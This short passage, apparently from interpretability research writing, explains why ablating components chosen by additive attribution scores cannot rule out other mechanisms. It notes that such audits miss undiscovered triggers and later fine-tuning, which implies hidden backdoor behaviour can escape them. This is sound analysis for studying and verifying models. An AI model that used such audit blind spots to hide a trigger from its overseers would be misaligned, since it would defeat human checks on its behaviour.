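Ablating the components with high additive scores exposes those that the scores overrated, but it misses components that the scores wrongly put near zero, because those are never tested. Ablation therefore gives much less support to the claim that nothing else implements a behaviour than to the claim that the tested components do. It also can't cover a trigger that nobody has found, or a model that someone fine-tunes again after the test.
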